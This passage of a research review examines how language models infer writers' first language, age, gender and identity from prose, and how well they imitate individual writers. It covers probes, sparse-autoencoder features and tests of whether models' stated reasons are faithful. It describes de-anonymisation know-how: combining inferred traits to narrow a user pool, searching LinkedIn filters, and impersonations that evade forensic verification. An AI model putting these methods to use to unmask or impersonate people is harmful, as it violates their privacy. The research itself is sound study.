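The best evidence that models use style comes from tests of whether they can identify a writer's first language. The essays, written by speakers of nine languages, averaged only 193 words, and random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Correcting the errors barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, so it was relying on more than mistakes. One Hindi speaker, for example, kept introducing points with "As we know", which survives correction. GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy when the essays were paraphrased, even though most of the meaning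 was preserved. Paraphrasing also lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-Plus, a 2026 model, from 76% to 25%.

*Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) also found that the probability a model assigns to a text after a prefix naming a possible first language is a useful signal of the writer's background. Hu and colleagues used the same likelihood method for individual authors rather than groups.

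### Stereotypes and invented details

A model that can use style may still give more weight to a stereotype. In 2025 Uluslu and colleagues added a sentence to the end of each essay that suggested the wrong nationality, such as a remark about drinking espresso standing at the bar. Although the prompt told the models to ignore such clues, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 96.5% to 31%, and Kimi K2's from 94% to 20%. The remark would be reasonable evidence if it were genuine, so the drop is partly a failure to follow instructions. Using separate prompts to examine grammar, vocabulary and other features before a final judgement almost eliminated the effect, but lowered Llama's score on unaltered essays to 74%.

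In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) chose three short exam answers about happiness because they contradicted stereotypes. The 17-year-old's was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to three labels giving age and gender. In a separate test, they estimated the writers' ages without labels.

| Model | Correct matches | Mean confidence | Correct estimates of the 17-year-old's age |
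|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Guessing would get a third of the matches right. The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Telling the models that the answers came from a community-college exam lowered Fable 5's score to 69%, while reminding them that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's to 84%. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model, but after seeing the right answers it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations.

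These percentages come from showing each model the same three texts many times, so they measure how consistently it read those texts, not how often it would be wrong about writers in general. Fable 5's drop from 94% to 26% still shows that choosing among three given people is much easier than estimating an age.

Models also add details they have no evidence for. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked them to write texts such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that on average 31% of the resulting claims had no basis and a further 11% relied on stereotypes. The combined share ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the small Qwen3-8B. Some invention was unavoidable, since the models had to describe apartments they knew almost nothing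 about. The judge also counted unsupported claims that happened to be true, so the figures measure how readily models go beyond the evidence rather than how often they are wrong.

### From traits towards a name

Each trait shrinks the pool of possible writers. Information theory measures this in bits, one for each halving of the pool. A trait shared by a fraction *p* of the pool is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits, and picking one person from 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits. Suppose a model correctly infers four traits of someone on a forum with 100,000 users (the figures are invented).

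| Trait | Share of all users | Bits on its own | Share of those remaining | Bits added | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Finland | 1 in 250 | 8.0 | 1 in 250 | 8.0 | 400 |
| First language is Finnish | 1 in 200 | 7.6 | 4 in 5 | 0.3 | 320 |
| Woman | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 80 |
| Software developer | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | 1 in 4 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Total | | 20.6 | | 12.3 | 20 |

Added up separately, the four traits seem more than sufficient to identify her. Together they leave 20 people, because most users who live in Finland also speak Finnish. For any two traits,

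bits(A and B) = log₂(1/P(A)) + log₂(1/P(B given A)).

A second attribute narrows the pool of possible writers less when the first already makes it likely. Unusual combinations narrow it more, so a first language of Portuguese would rule out a larger share of residents of Finland than of all users.

A model may also guess one trait from another. In a separate test with US census records, GPT-4 predicted people's income from facts such as their occupation, location and marital status almost as well as a classifier trained for the purpose. An income guessed this way adds no information about the writer beyond the traits it was guessed from.

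Errors reduce the information further. With two equally common genders, a guess that is right 86% of the time provides about 0.4 bits on average, rather than one bit. A search that required four inferred traits to match, each with a 90% chance of being right, would exclude the true author about a third of the time.

Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that location, gender and date of birth are enough to identify half of the US population. However, people seldom reveal their full date of birth in comments, and it provides about 8.5 bits more information than the year alone.

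In the Finnish example, the last 4.3 bits, needed to pick one person out of 20, are about 3 nats. At the earlier rate of 0.05 nats per token, 60 tokens of prose would supply them, but a model could use that evidence only if it knew how the 20 people write. Otherwise someone has to look for the person in other sources. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. For the ten most identifiable users, the researchers entered the attributes into LinkedIn's search filters to narrow the candidates. Lermen and colleagues' system for matching profiles across sites automates this kind of search.

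### A chatbot's estimate of its user

A model that can correctly guess a trait when asked may not estimate it during an ordinary conversation, or use the estimate in its other answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* by examining the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of Meta's Llama 2 Chat 13B.

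They first had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes to recover these traits from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(trait) = σ(θ · x),

where *x* is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

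On conversations kept out of training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. But the researchers had added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" before reading the activations, which can prompt the model to infer the answer. A second set of probes read the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and was still right 91% to 96% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the user when the model was about to answer an ordinary request.

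To test whether the model used its estimate of the user, Chen and colleagues changed the activations while the model was answering. Adding a multiple of the second probe's weights pushed the estimate towards, for example, a richer or poorer user. They did this with 30 questions per trait and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the kinds of user they were meant for. GPT-4 succeeded for 93% of the questions on gender, 97% on socioeconomic status and 100% on age and education. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot originally offered direct and connecting flights. With the estimate set to low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

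Nineteen people then used the chatbot while a display showed its estimates of them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Wrong estimates also affected the answers, as when a man whom the display showed as female received suggestions for dresses.

Changing the model's internal estimate of the user altered its answers to questions about other things, which is better evidence for the persona account than correct guesses are. But the evidence covers only four broad traits in one model from 2023, and the probes may have learned the stereotypes of the models that wrote the training conversations. It is also possible that the intervention simply made words about budget travel more likely, without changing any representation of a person.

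*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a program estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from only the internal state a model had built up while reading their comments. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. The internal state therefore contained information about age, but the result does not show that the model used it.

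Chen and colleagues treated the four traits as independent, so they did not test whether the estimates fit together as a description of one person, as the persona account implies they should. A researcher could test this by raising the estimate of a user's age and checking whether the estimates of education and occupation change to match.

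## Which features of the text, and which parts of the model, carry the signal

Researchers can test what a model relies on when it names an author by changing the text or the model's activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues changed the activations to test a chatbot's estimate of its user. Most of the evidence on authorship comes from changing the text.

### Topic, citations and paraphrase

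The simplest change is to withhold the text, as Desai and colleagues did when they gave Opus 5.5 only the keywords or abstracts of 34 recent papers. The first column counts only the model's guess at a senior researcher, and the second also counts its guess at an early-career one.

| What Opus 5.5 saw | Senior name was a co-author | Either name was a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 9% | 12% |
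| Title and abstract | 41% | 53% |
| Full text | 65% | 76% |

The model identified a co-author of 8 more papers from the full texts than from the abstracts, and citations may account for some of the difference. The researchers had removed bylines, bibliographies, acknowledgements and links to code, but not citations in the running text, and authors often cite their own earlier work.

Peer reviews separate topic from authorship better, because someone else wrote the paper under review. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of the 789 public reviews that Pangram did not label as AI-generated, compared with 2% when it saw only the paper's title and abstract. The review therefore contains nearly everything that identifies the reviewer, though this includes their objections and expertise as well as their phrasing.

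Some reviewers cite their own work, which is a more obvious clue to who they are. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the 106 public reviews that do this, against 17% of the other 1,453, so about a quarter of its correct answers came from 7% of the reviews. Many of the others are AI-generated, which lowers the 17% figure. Excluding AI-generated reviews raises Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews with no self-citation from 12.5% to 25%, still far below its 76% on reviews with one. Fable 5.2 also did better on papers that cite their authors' own work, naming a co-author of 72% of those 18 papers and 42% of the rest. But these comparisons are between different texts, and reviewers whose own work is worth citing may also be better known. Only deleting the citations from the same reviews would show how much they contribute.

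Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite each of the same texts twice, instructing it to make the author's style harder to identify while preserving the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the original authors. The figures for paraphrased texts are averages over the two rewrites.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, paraphrased | Argon, original | Argon, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
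| Contributed reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Public reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

A good paraphrase replaces the words, sentence structure and punctuation but keeps the claims, the plot and the works cited, so any accuracy that remains must come mostly from content. Opus 5.5 kept about 90% of its accuracy on papers and 80% on stories, but less than 40% on the contributed reviews. This order makes sense because a paper describes its authors' own research, while much of a review's subject matter comes from the paper under review. GPT-4o lost about two-thirds of its accuracy at identifying writers' first languages when the text was paraphrased, which suggests that recognising an author usually depends less on phrasing than recognising a first language does.

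However, the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is a poor measure of how much style contributes. Paraphrasing can lose details, and it makes a text look AI-generated, which might discourage a model from naming the right person. Some evidence is also partly style and partly content, such as the order in which a writer sets out an argument. Buterin thought habits of this kind had revealed his identity in translated text.

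A well-known writer's story may contain enough evidence in both its style and its content that either would identify the author, so a correct answer after paraphrasing doesn't show that the model ignored the style of the original. Opus 5.5 named the author for 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and for an average of 27.5 after paraphrasing. For most of those stories, content was enough. Style might have been enough too, but testing that would require keeping the writer's style and replacing everything the story is about.

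### Single sentences from 27 novelists

Long texts contain so many cues that they are hard to test separately. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, used single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 writers, published between 1839 and 1937.

They fine-tuned several models on 540 sentences from each of two novels per writer, then tested them on other sentences from those novels and on sentences from a third novel left out of training. A model that has learned only the features of particular books, such as characters' names, should do well on the first two novels and badly on the third.

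The best models were Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. Llama-3 correctly attributed 61% of about 8,200 test sentences, compared with 4% for guessing. Every method did worse on the withheld novels, but the best two models still attributed roughly one sentence in four correctly, about 6.5 times the rate for guessing. A sentence therefore contains some evidence of its author that holds across books, though much of what the models learned was specific to particular books.

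Wrong answers were concentrated on a few writers. George Gissing was among the two most common wrong answers for every language model, although he is one of the least famous of the 27 writers. In open-world naming, however, wrong answers tend to be famous people, such as Scott Alexander. Perhaps fame matters most when a model has to retrieve a name, and less after training has made every name on a short list equally available.

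### What Llama-3 already knew

All 81 novels are old and easy to find online, so Hicke and Mimno also tested the models before the further training. They told each model that it had seen the passage before and asked it to name the author. Llama-3 named the correct author for 33% of the sentences. Flan-T5 did so for one sentence out of more than 8,000.

| Author | Llama-3 before further training | Llama-3 after further training |
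|---|---|---|
| Charles Dickens | 88% | 44% |
| Marie Corelli | 1% | 62% |

The further training halved Llama-3's accuracy on Dickens. It still attributed 134 Dickens sentences correctly, 133 of which it had also attributed correctly before the training. Hicke and Mimno suggest that it lost some of what it had memorised and used the capacity to learn about writers such as Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist whom few people read now. Before the training, Llama-3 was more accurate on authors with longer Wikipedia pages (correlation 0.65). Afterwards, accuracy and page length were not significantly related.

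They treat a correct answer from the untrained model as a sign that it had memorised the text, because they assume it was unlikely to know each author's style. That assumption is doubtful, since later models name the authors of texts they can't have seen. Llama 3 8B averaged only 4% on Michel and colleagues' name-cloze test. The two studies used different books, but a model that remembers so little of the wording of classic novels probably did not recognise a third of these sentences word for word.

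Characters' names are a more likely explanation for many of the answers. A sentence that mentions Mrs Sowerberry can only come from *Oliver Twist*, and a model can identify the novel from her name without having memorised the sentence. A model that answered "Dickens" for most Victorian prose would also score highly on Dickens, so the 88% would be more informative alongside a count of how often the model attributed other authors' work to him.

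Flan-T5 couldn't name the authors, but it could already identify genres. On sentences from a separate set of 30 novels, it chose the right genre out of five 44% of the time, where chance is 20%. It evidently knew something about genres but had no usable knowledge of these particular authors.

### Removing punctuation, pronouns and word order

After the further training, Hicke and Mimno altered the test sentences to see which features the models depended on. The table gives the effects on sentences from withheld novels.

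| Change to the sentence | Effect on identifying the author |
|---|---|
| Remove capitals or punctuation | Slight drop |
| Mask proper nouns | Small drop, averaging 9% for Llama-3 and 4% for Flan-T5 over authors and genres |
| Mask all function words | Large drop |
| Mask the same number of random words | Larger drop, by a further 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5 |
| Shuffle the words | Large drop, leaving Flan-T5 less accurate than a method that only counts words |

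Removing capitals and punctuation hardly affected the models' accuracy on genre, and sometimes improved it. Habits of capitalisation and punctuation seem to belong to individual writers.

Losing any words hurts a model, so masking random words is an important control. It hurt these models at least as much as masking function words did. Without this control, the large drop from masking function words would have looked like confirmation of Mosteller and Wallace's preference for them. Huang, Murakami and Grieve reached a similar conclusion about content words, with weaker evidence.

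The result for pronouns is less secure. Masking them lowered Flan-T5's accuracy more than masking any other class of function word, and Hicke and Mimno conclude that pronouns matter for an author's style. But pronouns are very common, and Hicke and Mimno also found that the number of words masked almost entirely explained the differences between classes in the authorship test, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Pronoun use also depends on whether a book has a first-person narrator, which a novelist may change from one book to the next. Mosteller and Wallace had discarded pronouns for a related reason.

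Shuffling the words turns a sentence from *Oliver Twist* into one that begins "way said up dirty the dim Sowerberry". The collapse in accuracy shows that Flan-T5 depended on word order. It does not show how much information about the author word order contains, because the model was never trained on scrambled sentences and may have done badly for that reason. Stropkay and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining their models on the altered texts, which measures how much information about the author those texts still contain.

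### Inside the trained model

Hicke and Mimno then examined the internal workings of Flan-T5 in three ways. (They could not do this with Llama-3, because the compressed version they used did not expose the necessary values.)

Hicke and Mimno first calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the words of the input. The words with the highest average values were mostly characters' names and other rare words, which can decide a single case. Very common words such as "the", "of" and "and" had the highest totals, because each contributes a little to very many cases. Beyond that, they found the values hard to interpret.

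The second method measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of the sentence as it produces an author's name. Of the tokens that most distinguished one author from the others, 16% were punctuation and 26.5% were function words. For Dickens, the list also included "Oliver" and "Joe", because the test covered sentences from novels the model had trained on. "She" and "her" were distinctive of the female novelists, and "we", "us", "our" and "his" of the male novelists. This difference may reflect whom they wrote about more than how they wrote. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, since a model can attend to a word that doesn't affect its answer.

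The third method comes closest to a representation of an author. For each word, the researchers averaged the embeddings that Flan-T5 produced each time a given novelist used it. These embeddings depend on context, so the average reflects how the novelist used the word as well as that they used it. The model was more accurate on novelists whose usage differed more from the general average (similarity to that average had a correlation of −0.57 with accuracy) and on those whose test sentences more closely resembled their training sentences (a correlation of 0.66).

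Hicke and Mimno take this as evidence that the model recognises how authors use words. The first correlation is ambiguous, though, because a word an author never used counted as zero similarity, so an author with an unusual vocabulary would also look distinctive. Neither correlation was significant for genres.

Researchers applied all three methods to a model trained to choose among 27 names. A large model that names a blogger without such training might work differently. None of the methods involved changing the activations to test whether the model's answer would also change.

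### Features that mark a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did change the activations, to find out how a model distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. In symbols,

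x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ · dⱼ,

where *x* is the list of activations, *dⱼ* the direction that corresponds to feature *j*, *aⱼ* how strongly that feature is active, and *b* a constant. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing *x* and the number of active features, so nearly all the *aⱼ* are zero. Many of the remaining features match something a person can recognise, such as a place or a topic.

They asked two Gemma 2 models, from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they then calculated

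score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

Some features had high scores for all four kinds of name, and others did the reverse. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best features were in the middle layers of the network. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the models use these features, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer nearly every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. It also changed how strongly later parts of the network attended to the name when looking up facts. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

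The researchers had found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled whether the post-trained model refused. Post-training had apparently reused an existing signal. This might help explain why some assistants decline to name an author and others guess, but refusals often have other causes, such as concern about harming someone.

This kind of signal could plausibly also produce the familiarity ratings that Desai and colleagues collected, since their model received only a name. The evidence for this link is indirect. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, strengthening the features changed its answers only slightly, and it leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know.

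In these experiments, the prompt contained the name, and the model had to retrieve facts about it. Recognising the author of unsigned prose is a different task, because the model has to infer the name from the prose. Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether the feature for a familiar person becomes active when a model reads something that person wrote.

### A proposal to measure truesight

In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern (2025) proposes using sparse autoencoders to find out how much a model has inferred about a writer, including inferences that don't appear in its output. Gwern reports no experiment testing this proposal.

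1. Run an author's writing on many different subjects through a model and record which features are active.
2. Discard the features that change with the subject and keep those that recur. The result is a persona, in the sense of what the model has inferred about this writer.
3. Force one writer's persona to stay active while the model reads another writer's text, and measure how much worse its predictions become.
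4. Ask the model questions with the persona still active. If it answers "San Diego" when asked where it comes from, that is probably its best guess about the writer.

Gwern compares this to twin studies, which estimate how much genes matter without identifying particular genes. Researchers could likewise compare personas from two samples of one person's writing, or from relatives' writing, without knowing what each feature means. They could also find out how personas become more precise with more text, and which words reveal the most.

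The third step would quantify truesight. As an illustration, Gwern imagines that inferences about the author might improve prediction by 0.01 bits per character, or about 0.03 nats per token. This is the same order of magnitude as the 0.05 nats per token assumed in the earlier worked example.

Forcing the wrong persona would overstate the value of knowing the author, though, by about fivefold in the Hamilton and Madison example. Identifying the writer reduced the average loss by 0.177 nats for each choice between "on" and "upon", but a model that confidently assumed the wrong man would have a loss 0.934 nats higher than one that assumed the right man. Comparing the right persona with an average one would be fairer.

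The second step may also fail to remove all the content. Someone who writes about economics, films and parenting may bring the same politics to each. Such opinions arguably belong in the persona if the aim is to describe a person, but then the persona would not measure style.

A researcher could test the persona account directly by looking for features that activate both when a model reads a writer's name and when it reads that writer's unsigned prose, then suppressing them. The account predicts that the model would lose the ability to name the writer and also become worse at predicting the prose. Ferrando and colleagues have shown how to intervene on features for names, and Chen and colleagues have shown how to intervene on a model's estimates of a user's traits, but neither experiment tested the connection between a particular writer's name and prose.

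### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Reading a model's explanation seems the easiest way to learn which features it used. Desai and colleagues checked the explanations that four models gave for their guesses about ICML reviewers. Argon extracted every claim that was checkable outside the review, such as what somebody had published, and looked up 5,477 of them with Google Search. It found support for 95.9% of the claims it could assess.

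The models were therefore rarely inventing facts about the world. But their explanations contained 107,645 observations and only 8,448 checkable claims. The check did not cover most of the observations, which described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer. Fable 5.2's explanations came too late to be included. Even a perfect score would show only that the stated facts were true, not that the model had used them to reach its answer. Piper thinks Claude mostly invented its reasons for naming her afterwards, and this check provides no evidence against that.

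A model's reasons for naming an author can be true of the text but irrelevant to how it reached the name, because it can produce the name first and then find reasons that fit. Critics have written a lot about Joyce Carol Oates, so if the plot of "Lost Child" had suggested her name to Fable 5.2, the model could have recalled what they say about her prose and then found sentence fragments in the text to match. Its statements about the fragments would be accurate, even though it might have named her without them.

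This is less certain because the prompt made the models list their observations before giving a name, so the observations could have influenced the answer. In the related task of judging whether a person or an AI came up with a text's ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 85% with a bare question to 97% with a prompt that defined the terms and asked for structured reasoning. Writing out evidence may also help a model identify who wrote a text. But a model could instead settle on a name while reading and then choose observations to fit it, and the written explanation would look the same.

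Fable 5.2's explanations don't settle which features of a review identify its author. They were more likely to mention technical reasoning or earlier research when the model named the right ICML reviewer, and more likely to describe the standard layout of a review when it was wrong (the correlation between mentioning structure and being right was −0.36). Technical content may be what identifies reviewers, or the model may describe the layout only because it doesn't recognise the reviewer and has nothing better to describe.

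To test whether a feature that a model cites in its explanation affected its answer, researchers can change that feature and ask again. Desai and colleagues did this once, with models that were asked to tell human from AI writing. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it preceded language models. The researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed on either prose or ideas, about as many as when they repeated the original prompt. The dates were in the texts, but they seldom decided the answer. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same edit changed 30 of the 190 verdicts about ideas, against 11 on repetition, so its verdicts did depend on dates. Dates might have mattered more to Opus 5.5 in the few documents where it had cited one, because the test included every document that mentioned a year.

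The same method would work for authorship. Fable 5.2 cited the British spelling in Caspar Kaiser's review, so a researcher could change it to American spelling, ask the question many times with each version, and compare how often the model named him. Equally large edits to features it had not cited would serve as a control, as masking random words did for Hicke and Mimno. If editing the cited features had no greater effect than the control edits, the explanation would not describe what the model relied on. Editing the cited features one at a time could miss the effect of features that can substitute for each other, so the researcher would also need to edit them together.

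Another check is to give the model a wrong name and ask why that person wrote the text. If it can make an equally detailed and accurate case for that person, a persuasive explanation of its own answer is little evidence that the features it mentions led to that answer.

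## Recognising a writer and imitating one

Mosteller and Wallace could tell that Madison had written an essay, but their word counts would not have helped them write one in his style. By contrast, the persona account predicts that a language model that can name the writer of an unsigned passage can also write like that person.

Desai and colleagues tested this with 565 Reddit accounts. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a subreddit (one of Reddit's topical forums) and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 without the username and asked who had written it. They counted an imitation as successful if the model named the user for at least one of the two comments.

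| Does Opus 5.5 rate the username as familiar? | Can it name the user from real comments? | Accounts | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

Among the accounts whose names Opus 5.5 rated as familiar, it succeeded in imitating the user about eleven times as often when it could also recognise the user's real comments. Desai and colleagues conclude that the knowledge that lets a model recognise a writer also lets it imitate that writer.

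The test's main weakness is that Opus 5.5 both wrote the comments and judged them. It had failed to name 219 of the familiar users from their real comments, so it would probably have failed to name them from perfect imitations too. The 4% is therefore almost no evidence that those imitations were bad, and the same is true of the zero.

The 74 successes are better evidence, because they show that Opus 5.5 put something into the comments that later helped it name the right user. That may not have been style, since the model could choose what to write about and could have picked a user's favourite project or complaint. In a small forum, it might also name the same prominent user for almost any comment. Asking it for comments in the same subreddit without giving a username would show how often that happens.

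A model that judges its own imitations has the same misconceptions when it judges as when it writes. If Opus 5.5 wrongly believed that a user often used semicolons, it could add them to the imitation and then count them as evidence that the user wrote it. But its beliefs about the 166 accounts can't be entirely wrong, since they were good enough to identify real comments.

The 31 accounts that Opus 5.5 recognised but did not rate as familiar fit the idea of a shared persona less well. The model could name these users from their prose, but when given their names it seldom wrote prose that it recognised as theirs. This resembles the one-way recall that Berglund and colleagues found for facts. But the group is small, and the model may also have recognised these users less reliably.

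Claude Fable 5.2 would make a useful second judge, because some of the 219 users must be people whom it can name and Opus 5.5 can't. If Fable 5.2 could also name those people from Opus 5.5's imitations of them, Opus 5.5 would be able to imitate people it can't recognise.

### Imitating ordinary people from samples

Several studies have used independent judges, but they also changed the task by giving the model samples of an ordinary person's writing, so it did not need to know the person beforehand.

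Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate 400 journalists, Enron employees, forum users and bloggers. For each text, a model received five other texts by the same person and a summary of what to write. The evaluation included classifiers trained on the real authors' work. The table shows how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right author when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the imitations.

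| Genre | Real texts | Imitations from five samples | Texts from the summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Emails | 80% | 60% | 29% |
| Forum posts | 90% | 36% | 19% |
| Blog posts | 96% | 44% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate people better in structured genres such as news than in informal ones, but the news result may have another explanation. As the last column shows, Gemini did nearly as well on news without seeing any of the journalist's work, presumably because each journalist covers particular subjects and the summary revealed the subject. The samples raised the score by only 4 points for news, but by 25 for blogs. They evidently helped Gemini imitate the bloggers, though its imitations remained far less recognisable than the bloggers' real posts.

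A second judge, trained for authorship verification, compared each imitation with the real text on the same subject. It accepted 97% of Gemini's imitations of news articles and 21% of its imitations of blog posts as the work of the same author. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and had it rewrite another person's emails, text messages or tweets in that style. They tested the results with six forensic verification methods, including a version of the impostors method, and found that GPT-4o did not reproduce individual style well enough to pass. Some of the methods rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected real texts by someone other than the person imitated.

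Shunichi Ishihara's group has studied product reviews. In *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, Thompson and Ishihara (2025) gave ChatGPT one-shot training on texts by 50 Amazon reviewers. Zeng and Nini report that ChatGPT mostly reverted to its own exaggerated vocabulary. *ChatGPT's ability to imitate writing styles* (Ishihara, 2026) revisits the subject with an analysis guided by forensic text comparison. Both articles recommend regular retesting as models improve.

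The group's next study, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), did that with six newer models and the 100 most consistent of 2,144 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, each model read three reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different category of product. The study used LUAR, an authorship embedding, to measure the distance between each imitation and the samples. An imitation passed if that distance was below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of real texts by the same person from pairs by different people.

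Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Real reviews by two different people were 0.371 apart on average. Claude's imitations were about that far from their targets (0.377), and those by the GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok were further away. By this measure, a real review by another person would usually have matched the target better than GPT-5.2's imitation did.

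Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Across all the reviewers, its reviews contained 743 sentences copied word for word from the samples, and 690 when the prompt forbade copying. The reviewers' own two sets of reviews shared only 58 sentences. However, some repetition is part of a person's style, and the other five models reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did, even when the prompt did not mention copying.

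Despite these failures, a determined attacker may still get past verification methods. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues, who used open models in more strategic attacks and got impersonations past verification systems in up to 78% of attempts. An impersonation that a verification system catches might also still fool a friend or relative.

### Why recognition is easier

A few strong cues may be enough to recognise a writer, because they only have to favour one person over the other candidates. A convincing imitation has to get nearly everything right, including the habits that nobody notices. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart, because she used semicolons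 for a different grammatical purpose.

The same likelihoods that identify an author can measure how much evidence accumulates against an imitation. Let *p* be the probability that the real author would choose a word, *q* the probability that the imitator would, and *n* the number of tokens. An ideal judge, who knew both sets of probabilities, would on average gather

evidence against the imitation = n · Σ q(word) · ln[q(word) / p(word)],

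with the sum averaged over the positions in the text. Suppose the imitator is very good and the sum is only 0.01 nats per token, a fifth of the advantage assumed in the earlier worked example. After 1,000 tokens the evidence comes to 10 nats, or odds of 22,000 to 1 against the imitation. The text could still fit the target much better than it fits anyone else, so a method choosing from a list of candidates would name the target.

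In Wang and colleagues' results, imitations could resemble the right person without passing as that person's work. On a smaller set of blog posts, 83% of imitations were closer to their target's style profile than to other bloggers' profiles, about the same as for real posts in the full set (82%). Yet the trained verifier accepted only 19% of those imitations. The two tests used different features, so the gap has more than one possible cause.

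A model can also know a habit perfectly and still fail to reproduce it. Models choose each token with a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly they favour likely tokens over unlikely ones. With two possible words, a word of probability *p* appears at temperature *T* with probability

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

If a writer uses "upon" in 10% of the places where "on" would also fit, a model imitating the writer at temperature 0.7, the setting Gupta and Ishihara used, would write "upon" in about 4% of them. At temperature 0, which Wang and colleagues used, it would never write "upon". Temperature doesn't affect recognition in this way, because the model can use the full 10% when it reads the word.

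Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since low settings make text less varied, and Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than human writing. They think this is partly why the verification methods rejected the imitations. The likelier cause is the assistant's own way of writing. Gupta and Ishihara could tell the six models' reviews from one another and from human reviews with 87% accuracy using word counts alone, although every review was supposed to sound like somebody else. Post-training rewards answers in the assistant's manner, which makes it harder for the model to imitate someone else. But all of these models were assistants, so only a comparison with their base models could show how much of the problem comes from post-training.

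Gupta and Ishihara also found that the two abilities may depend on different qualities in a writer. Distinctive writers should be easier to recognise, but they were no easier to imitate. Consistent writers were, with correlations of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude between the spread of a person's reviews and the imitation's distance from them. (Part of this may come from the measure, since any text will on average lie further from a scattered set of reviews than from a tight one.)

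### One persona or two skills

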